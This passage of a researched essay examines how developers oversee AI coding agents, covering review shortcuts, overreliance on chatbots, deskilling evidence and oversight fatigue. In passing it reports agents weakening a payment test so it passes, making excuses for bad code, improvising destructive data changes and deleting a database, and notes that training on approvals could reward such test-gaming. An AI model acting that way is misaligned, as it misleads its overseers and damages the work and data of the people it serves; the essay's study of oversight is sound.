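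A comment giving the reason would have prevented this. Storey calls the lack of a written record of a system's goals, limits and reasons "intent debt". People can often work out later what code does, but the reason for it may not be in the code.

Storey's main example is a team of students building a product in her entrepreneurship course. By the eighth week, simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey questioned them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should work together. This is a teacher's account of one team in a course that rewarded speed. Student projects also stalled this way before AI, and she had no comparable team working without it.

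Storey accepts that the problem is old and that nobody understands all of a large system. A team needs only enough shared understanding to change the system safely. She argues that AI makes the gap in understanding grow faster, because writing even bad code by hand forces a programmer to form some idea of how it works, while accepting AI-written code does not. That is plausible, but the warning signs she suggests are hard to attribute to AI. Reluctance to change the code, surprising results and newcomers who take a long time to settle in are also common in teams that write everything themselves.

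A stronger objection is that people may no longer need to understand code in advance if an agent can explain it on request. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% already used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Asking later is reasonable for a prototype that the team will throw away, and often for questions about what code does, but it is riskier for questions about why the code was written that way. An agent asked about the rounding rule a year later might find the old price list, or it might give a convincing but wrong explanation. Storey warns that generated explanations can make a team appear to understand its code and so make the debt harder to notice.

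### How seventeen developers supervise agents

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed did four kinds of oversight work. They did some of it before the agent had a task, writing standing instructions about the project or listing things the agent must never delete. One developer spent a lot of time on this, while another had barely touched the default settings.

They also planned with the agent. They questioned its plan, divided the work into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines themselves. Several did this so they would have less to review later.

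The interview participants rarely monitored agents live. They gave their agents small tasks, which often finished before there was much to watch. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning as it worked, though some took an unusually long run as a sign of trouble. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed a year later did watch their agents, so habits may have changed as tasks grew longer.

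Most of the conversation was about reviewing the finished work. Developers reviewed it more thoroughly when more was at stake. One developer read and approved every line, because his colleagues' decisions rely on him knowing exactly how his code works. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes he only wanted to demonstrate.

The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All were regular users, and most worked at well-resourced firms. Interviews with 17 such people can show which habits exist, but not how common they are or how often they lead to mistakes.

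### Four shortcuts and how they fail

Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts that participants used because they couldn't review everything. The researchers regard these as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Each is reasonable in some conditions, and the invented examples of failure below show what those conditions are.

Some developers relied on the agent's plan to tell them what it would do. One said he looked at the plan and didn't care what happened in between. This works for a short task with a specific plan, especially if the list of changed files matches it. It fails when a step goes wrong and the agent improvises. Suppose Ruth approves a plan to move old invoices to a new component. The component can't read 300 of them, so the agent recreates them from current customer records. Every step of the plan has been carried out, but those invoices now show customers' present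 addresses instead of the ones at the time of sale, so the shop's accounts are wrong.

Developers also took passing tests as proof that code was correct. One argued that if people could guarantee the tests, nobody would need to look at the code, though people would have to take full responsibility for those tests. Relying on tests is reasonable when they cover the behaviour that matters and the agent can't weaken them the way it did in Ruth's checkout session. But even tests that haven't been weakened check only what somebody thought of. Suppose the shop gives 10% off orders over $100. A customer spends $110, gets the discount, returns a $60 item and keeps the discount on the rest. All the tests pass, because none of them includes a return.

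A third habit was to skim the code, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd. Skimming is a good way to spot a needless function or a change far bigger than the task required, but a poor way to notice missing code. For example, an agent might build a page where customers can view a past order by its number. The summary may be accurate and every function sensibly named, but if no line checks that the order belongs to the person asking, anyone who types another number can read a stranger's name and address.

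Finally, developers trusted agents in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line, and they "looked legit". Trust is reasonable here if the user can judge the outcome without expertise, or if an error would do little harm. Another participant gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This check works best when the agents' errors are unrelated. If each is wrong 10% of the time, both will then be wrong only 1% of the time. But if Ruth asks two agents for the sales tax in a country where she has never sold anything, and both consult the same outdated web page, they will agree on the wrong rate and she won't know enough to be suspicious.

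Mitchell and colleagues cite these shortcuts as evidence that people become less able to oversee AI as they use it. The interviews can't establish a decline, because nobody measured how the same developers reviewed code before they had agents. People also take these shortcuts with their colleagues' code, skimming it and trusting its tests.

### Wrong answers from chatbots

Experiments can show more directly whether people accept wrong answers, but the main ones used chatbots, not agents. Participants asked a question and read the reply, without having to supervise a long task or review code changes.

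Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. In the first of three experiments, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to give the tempting wrong answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random.

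| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they gave that answer 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning the adoption of an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person hands over a limited task but keeps reasoning, as when using a calculator.

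The 79.8% figure makes the effect look larger than it was, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without any help. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. People consulted it on only 52.8% of those puzzles, so if it made no difference to the others, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer correct answers (14.3 / 0.528). That is still a large effect, but only about a third of 79.8%.

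Overall, people with access to the chatbot solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for those who worked alone, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not necessarily irrational.

The effect on confidence is more worrying for anyone who reviews an agent's work. Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for the others, but their accuracy was only about five points higher. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to get more wrong advice. In the later experiments, neither time pressure nor feedback combined with payment for correct answers removed the harm from wrong advice.

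Storey thinks this misplaced confidence helps explain why teams overlook cognitive debt, since people who feel they understand a system have no reason to study it. Osmani believes that most programmers slip from offloading into surrender without noticing (*Cognitive Surrender*, 2026). Both ideas are reasonable, but a one-minute puzzle is very different from a program that a team works on for years. In experiments closer to Ruth's work, developers have missed faults that researchers planted in code.

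People may also become less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect when the AI's advice was wrong, even when participants had a reason to be accurate. This matters because a reviewer who says "I don't understand this" is often the last person who can stop a bad change. However, the study used questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with an AI that is usually right.

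Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people hand over judgement outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let Claude make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

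The low figure for software isn't very reassuring, because the ratings treat handing over a technical task as harmless. A programmer who asks for code and uses it without reading it would count as having given up nothing. The ratings also measure potential harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, though several of their findings are unflattering to Claude, such as that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations their method flagged.

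### Twice the output without more reverts

If accepting poorly understood work were as harmful as the warnings suggest, the harm should be visible where agents write most of the code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's head of technology set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

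By the end, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as they had in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers hadn't reached the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues attribute a roughly 1.5-fold increase to AI, but they are unsure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using it.

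Human review didn't keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company also had about 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, and roughly nine times as many that no person reviewed. Reviewers left written comments on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the total grew faster. Those who approved code without commenting may still have read it.

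Other evidence on review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests written by people together with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people, although they merged faster. The additional comments might reflect closer attention or more problems to point out.

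Despite the thinner review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged fell only from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature.

### What a flat revert rate can show

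The merge rate is a weaker measure than the revert rate, because it partly reflects how strict reviewers are. If they approve more changes without reading them, bad changes merge as easily as good ones. A revert happens after the merge, when a change has had a chance to go wrong.

The flat revert rate is good evidence that there was no surge in changes that quickly and obviously broke things. Such a surge was a real possibility with that many pull requests going through without human review. Tests and automated review may have caught much of what human reviewers no longer looked for.

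Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.8 times. Each pull request was therefore less likely to be reverted, but developers had more reverts to deal with.

A revert also requires somebody to notice a problem, trace it to a particular pull request and decide to undo all of it. None of Ruth's three mistakes would necessarily lead to one. The deleted invoices were never part of a pull request. The payment test was altered, so it no longer alerts her to the fault. When somebody notices refunds on delivered orders, the team will probably add the missing limit and keep the button. Ruth's shop could therefore have a revert rate of zero despite all three mistakes. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not capture defects, serious failures in use or how hard the code is to maintain.

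Cognitive debt could grow without affecting the revert rate. The rule for island parcels is correct, so nobody has a reason to undo it, and not understanding it becomes a problem only when somebody needs to change it. The company's records leave little time for such a need to arise, because the share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025 and the data end in April 2026.

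In a controlled experiment by Borg and others, which He and colleagues mention, developers who extended code that other people had written with AI help were at no measurable disadvantage. The result is reassuring about technical debt, but those developers were new to the code whether or not AI had helped write it, so the experiment couldn't measure what a team loses when its own members never understood the code they accepted.

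## Whether supervising agents erodes the skill to supervise them

Ruth can review her agents' code because she spent years writing and repairing code herself. If agents now do most of that work, she may slowly become a worse reviewer, and a colleague who has used agents since starting the job may never become a good one. Delegating too much would then do more harm than any single bad command or unread diff, because people would become less able to supervise agents each year.

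### Bainbridge's control rooms

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants where a computer runs the process and an operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. Skilled operators can bring a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while beginners overshoot and have to correct. But manual skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may control the process like a beginner. Operators also tend to take over when the process is behaving strangely, which calls for more skill than usual.

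Operators also need knowledge to work out what has gone wrong. Bainbridge argued that people gain this knowledge only by using it and seeing the result, and recall it easily only if they use it often. Many operators of her day had learned by running plants by hand, and she reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. The most successful automated systems, whose operators rarely have to step in, might therefore need the most operator training.

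A pilot may have to take over within seconds, but Ruth can stop an agent and spend the afternoon relearning how the payment page works. Bainbridge made a similar distinction and thought a process should shut down automatically where stopping it is simple and cheap. But Ruth will stop the agent only if she notices something is wrong, and noticing also takes knowledge.

### The argument about agents

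Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's idea to AI agents. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People need certain skills to oversee an agent reliably, such as critical judgement and knowledge of the field.
2. People acquire and keep these skills by practising them.
3. Agents take over the work that gave people this practice.
4. Using agents therefore makes people worse at overseeing agents.

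How much skill oversight takes depends on the task. Ruth can spot the wrong name on a product photo without knowing how to program, but she would need to know a lot about programming to see that a payment test passes for the wrong reason. Even with Bun's tests to rely on, Sumner needed skill to recognize his agents' excuses for bad code. A direct test of whether skill improves oversight would plant errors in agents' work and compare how many errors skilled and less skilled people catch. The studies of learning and skill loss described below measured skills rather than oversight, so it is an inference that weaker skills lead to worse oversight.

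Agents also take away only some of the practice. Developers in the JetBrains survey were still involved in writing about half of their code. Reviewing is practice too, at least for those who read the code. Skills erode only if the remaining practice is too little to maintain them, and that depends on how people use agents.

Discussions of the argument often treat three effects as one. Suppose an agent's repair to the payment page is wrong and nobody at the shop notices. A new colleague may have missed the error because he never learned how payments work. Ruth may have known five years ago and forgotten, or she may still know but not have thought it through because the agent's summary sounded convincing. Lessons would help the colleague, and practice would help Ruth if she had forgotten, but neither would help much if she wasn't using what she knew.

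In the chatbot experiments on tempting puzzles, people failed to use abilities they probably had. They accepted wrong answers within minutes, far too soon to have lost any skill.

### Programmers learning a new library

The best evidence that people learn less with AI help comes from Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for making a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that counts the seconds while other parts of the program run. A randomly chosen half could also consult a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

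Participants who had worked with the assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). That is a gap of 17 percentage points, or about a quarter fewer marks for the group with AI. Shen and Tamkin call it a 17% difference, but they also give it as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is closer to 15 points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, so a typical member of the group without AI would have beaten roughly three quarters of the group with it. Each group had 26 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster.

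The median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and the gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin think that people learned by fixing errors themselves. This is plausible, although they had not planned to compare question types.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants in the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

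| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
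| Repeatedly had it check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or worked from concepts averaged about 69%, slightly more than the 67% average of the group without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33%. These results don't establish that asking questions cancels the harm, because the groups are tiny and, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out, the participants chose their own methods. People who ask why something works would probably have scored above 67% without any help.

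Participants who retyped the assistant's code learned no more than those who pasted it, so Ruth probably wouldn't keep her skills just by retyping what her agents write.

Other experiments suggest that AI help doesn't always reduce learning, but that having the AI do the work often does. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates write an essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without an AI assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reports that access to the assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and that most of the gain remained a week later. Students who used the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants, AI help lowered later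 unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

People normally use an agent by having it do the work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than the chat assistant they studied, because agents require even less of the user, but they didn't test this. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) gave students coding agents and reports that the students could finish tasks without understanding the code. That this weakens their skills over a longer period is still a conjecture.

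The participants in Shen and Tamkin's study had never used Trio, so the result is about failing to learn a skill, not losing one, although *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites it as evidence of "skill atrophy". The result also extends to experienced programmers, who are still beginners at a library they haven't used. The group with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, and more than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, describes them as "mostly junior".

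### Endoscopists before and after AI

The most cited evidence on the loss of existing skills comes from medicine. Endoscopists examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with examinations done without it in the three months after.

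The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, so something other than AI could explain the drop. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and the new patients may have differed in ways the researchers didn't record. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been unusually high by chance.

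The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI a few months earlier. If lost skill explains the whole drop, they had lost more than the AI could make up for. A simpler explanation is that the later patients had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues did find shifts in patients' sex and the use of sedation that should have raised detection, but the later patients were also slightly younger, which would lower it.

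van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that endoscopists may have shifted their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as making sure they see the whole surface of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in no other study.

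Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, have since followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a growth of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
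| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after they stopped using AI than before they started. The less experienced endoscopists did better while using it, but almost none of the gain remained after they stopped, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. They also had more practice by then, which could have hidden a small loss.

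This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result, because the two ranges overlap. The Norwegian figures for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a growth, and the Polish figures are compatible with a fall as small as 11%. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

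Pedersen and colleagues suggest another explanation, that any deskilling may be temporary. They measured performance after the AI had gone, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The endoscopists would then still have had the skill but not been using it. Three months seems a short time to forget something learned over 28 years, but long enough to get used to a machine pointing at the screen and to look less carefully when it is off. If so, a user who turns off her agents to do a job by hand may need time to get back into the habit of looking carefully.

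### Following programmers over time

To find out whether programmers lose skills, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided work repeatedly over months or years, ideally after assigning some of them at random to use agents. No published study of agent users appears to have done this.

*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) comes closer than most studies to measuring whether the skill erodes, following professional engineers for six months. But it examines how they experience their work with AI and does not test whether they can still do it without AI. It also cites a review of 39 studies on AI assistants and productivity, most of which did not follow people over time.

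The evidence for the argument is uneven. People can accept wrong answers without using what they know, and they can finish a task with AI while learning little from it. Disputed evidence from medicine suggests that experts do worse when their AI is off, but there is no comparable measurement for people who supervise agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite brain recordings that showed reduced connectivity while people used AI to write essays, but recordings made during AI use are little evidence of what those people could do afterwards.

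### How a decline could feed itself

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor oversight may make agents worse. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and judge agents partly by how often users approve of their work. A tired user approves quickly, especially if the agent's explanation reads well. If developers count that approval as success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans over work that would pass a careful check, even if nobody intends it.

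If Ruth's acceptance of the altered payment test became training data, it would reward the agent for changing the test. The planted-command experiment and Sharma and colleagues' study of thumbs-up ratings both suggest that users' approval is a poor guide to quality.

But this shows only that the signal is bad. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop only as a potential one and give no example of an agent that got worse because of it. Developers can also train agents using tests or feedback from other AI models. Mitchell and colleagues think the move towards AI feedback further weakens human correction, but it would also limit the damage from careless approvals, because human approvals would count for less.

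A decline in Ruth's skill could also lead her to review less, which would weaken her skill further. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of containing an error that would cost $1,000, and a review takes $20 of her time. If she catches 70% of errors, the review saves $35 on average, so she should do it. If her skills fade until she catches only 35%, the review saves $17.50, which is less than it costs. She should then stop reviewing, by the criterion for when a check is worth its cost, and would lose the practice that might have restored her skill. The criterion leaves out the value of a check as practice, which is small for any one check but can add up over a year.

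### Whether the lost skills still matter

Ruth may need different skills in future. If agents write the code, she could get worse at writing it and better at specifying what she wants and checking what she gets. This assumes that people can learn to check code without first learning to write it, and Shen and Tamkin's results only partly support that assumption. Their quiz required no code writing. It tested finding faults, reading code and understanding concepts, all of which a supervisor needs, and the AI group still did worse. But the participants who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it scored highest of all. Only two people worked this way, so their scores show that people can learn like this but not that they usually do.

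Earlier tools also took over skills that few people miss. Van de Sande and colleagues mention calculators and autopilot. Calculators are so reliable that people rarely need to check them by hand, and people can usually spot a mistyped number by roughly estimating the answer. The comparison holds for AI agents only if they are similarly reliable or if people can notice their errors without the lost skill. Autopilot is a less reassuring example because Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to the letters, cite research in which heavy use of automation had weakened pilots' manual flying.

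Mitchell and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They also doubt that people have time to adapt while agents keep changing. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. They partly accept another objection, that better explanations and records would solve the problem, but argue that tired or unskilled users may not use them well.

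Finally, better agents may need less oversight. With the earlier numbers, an agent that errs 5% of the time and a reviewer who catches 70% of errors leave an expected loss of $15 per change (0.05 × 0.3 × $1,000). Suppose the agent's error rate falls to 1%, while Ruth's skill declines until she catches only 35% of errors. The expected loss falls to $6.50 (0.01 × 0.65 × $1,000). The shop would then be safer than before, even if Mitchell and colleagues are right that using agents makes people worse at overseeing them.

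Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances that would make oversight unnecessary. The calculation allows for imperfect agents, but it assumes that people won't trust agents with more as the agents improve. If Ruth moves the improved agent to work where an error costs $5,000, the expected loss rises to $32.50, more than twice what it was at the start.

Ruth also has to know that the agent has improved. When she caught 70% of its errors, an agent that erred 5% of the time appeared to err 3.5% of the time. Once she catches only 35%, the same agent appears to err 1.75% of the time. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a user who disagrees with an agent less and less may be growing acquiescent while the agent stays the same. Ruth could find half as many errors, conclude that the agent has become twice as reliable, and give it more work.

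## Mental fatigue from supervising agents

Ruth may judge her agents' work well at nine in the morning and badly at four in the afternoon. She hasn't lost any skill, and a night's sleep will probably restore her judgement.

### Fatigue, stress and burnout

Mental fatigue is short-term exhaustion of attention and working memory, which rest relieves. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) quotes a finance director who went back and forth with AI over a piece of work until they could no longer tell whether it made sense. The director stopped and returned to the work the next day, when they could think again.

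Stress is the strain of facing demands or threats that a person may not be able to cope with. It doesn't require mental effort. Ruth could spend an idle afternoon worrying that she will lose her job because of agents, and she could be mentally tired after a day of difficult programming that she enjoyed.

Burnout is exhaustion and detachment caused by chronic stress at work, and it lasts longer than a weekend off can fix. Gabriella Kellerman of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) warns in UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it's affecting your business* (2026) that employers who look only for burnout will miss mental fatigue from AI. The two are easy to confuse. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* is mostly about fatigue, despite its headline.

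Fatigue might turn into burnout if Ruth never had time to recover, but the evidence on AI and burnout is mixed. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* found that studies rarely linked the two through a single pathway. One study connected them through job stress, another through job insecurity and work that interfered with family life. Most of the studies were observational. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* says Google's yearly survey of software teams found no correlation between adopting AI and burnout. But The Work Forward's newsletter article *AI Brain Fry* cites research by the freelancing platform Upwork in which the heaviest AI users had burnout rates 88% higher. None of these results is specifically about people who supervise agents.

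### Why supervision tires people

When Ruth writes code herself, she knows which lines were easy and can relax over them. An agent's code looks equally tidy throughout, so she has to stay alert on every line. *Risk perception and generative AI discontinuance intention* argues that fluent AI text seems easy to read but is harder to verify thoroughly, and that the extra effort causes fatigue. The nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* similarly complained of having to check chatbots' answers for invented citations and wrong drug data, and of frequent false alarms from other clinical AI. Neither source is about agents, so this fatigue can arise wherever people check AI output closely.

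Each time Ruth switches sessions, she has to recall the task and usually has to make a decision right away. *Human Oversight and Overload*, a column by Garousi (2026), describes how AI increases the number of small decisions in each task. Engineers in an earlier field study asked for code to check incoming data and got alternative versions, optional settings and extra functions, then had to work out which version suited the rest of their system. The column draws on eight sources, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners. The eighth, an academic study that recorded heart rate variability, reports that repeatedly evaluating and adapting AI output increases mental fatigue.

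Agents also take over much of the easy work that used to come between hard decisions. Renaming files or typing out a familiar function let Ruth rest a little. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that psychologists think people need such mindless tasks to recover. Jason Lemkin, whose database the Replit agent deleted, has since moved much of his company's sales work to agents. According to The Work Forward, he finds that managing one takes three to four hours a week, about as long as managing an employee. Supervising ten agents at four hours each would fill a 40-hour week.

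In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 59% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 57% said the same of not knowing whether output was correct and complete. Tracking changes across files and sessions scored similarly, so these three demands are too close to rank.

### The Boston Consulting Group survey

The most widely quoted figures on AI and mental fatigue come from *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, *Harvard Business Review*, March 2026). In January, the researchers surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. Among those who used AI, 14% said they had at some point experienced mental fatigue from "excessive use of, interaction with, and/or oversight of AI tools" beyond their cognitive capacity. The researchers call this "AI brain fry".

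Some respondents described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slow decisions. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that the share reporting "AI brain fry" ranged from 6% in legal departments to 26% in marketing. In an interview on Hard Fork's *A.I. Goes to War + Is 'A.I. Brain Fry' Real?* (2026), Bedard suggested that marketers often haven't defined when an image or a campaign is good enough to stop working on it. She added that the survey wasn't designed to explain the differences between departments.

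The Decoder, UNLEASH and Rogelberg (2026), in *'AI brain fry' is real*, give the main comparisons:

| Workers | Measure | Compared with other workers |
|---|---|---|
| Whose use of AI needed a lot of oversight | Mental effort | 14% more |
| | Mental fatigue | 12% more |
| | Information overload | 19% more |
| Who reported brain fry | Decision fatigue | 33% more |
| | Minor errors | 11% more |
| | Major errors | 39% more |
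| | Intention to quit | 34% against 25% |
| Who used AI to replace repetitive tasks | Burnout score | 15% lower |

The differences linked to oversight are modest. On a five-point scale, a 12% increase would be a rise from 2.5 to 2.8. The differences also cover other uses of AI besides agents. Rogelberg gives reading and interpreting a language model's text as an example of high oversight, and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. Someone who checks a chatbot's drafts all day could therefore count as a heavier supervisor than someone whose agent files expenses.

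Routine work can rest someone's attention and still wear them down if they dislike it, so the lower burnout scores don't necessarily contradict the idea that people need routine work to recover. What replaces that work also matters. Bedard guesses that people who hand over repetitive tasks spend the time on things that give them energy, and these respondents did report feeling more socially connected at work. If Ruth filled the time with more agent sessions, she might not benefit in the same way.

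### Three tools or three agents

Respondents' ratings of their own productivity rose significantly from one AI tool to two, peaked at three and fell at four or more. The Decoder reports this result for tools but then discusses it as a limit on multitasking with agents. The Work Forward reports a drop for "AI tools", then warns managers that harmful effects begin at three simultaneous agents. Rogelberg refers only to tools, as did the hosts of Hard Fork when they asked Bedard about the result, so the peak is at three tools, not three agents.

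Ruth runs all three of her sessions in the same product, so she is using one tool, and would be even with 20 sessions. Exame's *Brain fry* (2026) describes a hypothetical analyst who uses four different assistants for emails, meeting summaries, spreadsheets and research. That analyst is already past the peak but may not be running any agents.

The survey therefore doesn't support Osmani's limit of three to four sessions, even though the numbers are similar. It also doesn't show that a fourth tool makes people less productive, because people with four tools may already have more fragmented jobs or employers who pressure them to adopt new products.

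### Weaknesses of the survey

The 14% is hard to interpret because respondents had to report fatigue and its cause in a single answer. A worker who is exhausted after ten hours of meetings, emails and AI has to guess how much of it was due to AI. The question was also about "excessive" use, and almost anything is tiring in excess. Since it covered any time in the past, one bad afternoon counts as much as daily exhaustion. A matching question about meetings would have provided a comparison. If 40% had said that meetings had exhausted them in this way, 14% for AI would seem low.

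The group with brain fry was also small, with at most about 208 people (14% of the 1,488 respondents, if all of them used AI). At that size, the nine-point gap in intention to quit amounts to about 19 people, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 16 points. The interval would be wider if fewer respondents used AI.

Respondents counted their own errors, so people who felt foggy may have made more major errors or may only have remembered more. Major errors were those that affected safety, outcomes or important decisions, according to Help Net Security. People who felt foggy may also have done more work. Someone who finishes 39% more tasks with the same care will make 39% more errors.

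Some people may also have answered every question more negatively. Workers who said their employer valued work-life balance had fatigue scores 28% lower than others, a larger difference than the 12% linked to oversight. Such employers may protect people from fatigue, but contented people may rate both their employer and their energy more favorably.

Bedard told Hard Fork that her team had expected brain fry to correlate with burnout and found that it didn't. This suggests that general discontent isn't the whole explanation, since unhappy workers should have scored high on both. It is also the survey's best evidence that the two conditions are distinct, but UNLEASH goes too far in reporting that people with brain fry "did not have burnout". No correlation means that burnout was about as common among them as among other workers.

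BCG's summary of *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* says that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion. Its notice about the same article says that brain fry can increase errors and the intention to quit. A single survey can't show that brain fry causes either. For example, a worker who already wants to leave may resent having to use AI and find it more tiring.

BCG also has an interest in the result, because it advises companies on adopting AI and the researchers recommend redesigning work around it. When the hosts of Hard Fork raised this, Bedard said she cares deeply about the data and has seen the strain herself while working with more than 100 companies. The conflict of interest makes an independent repetition more valuable, though it doesn't make the answers false.

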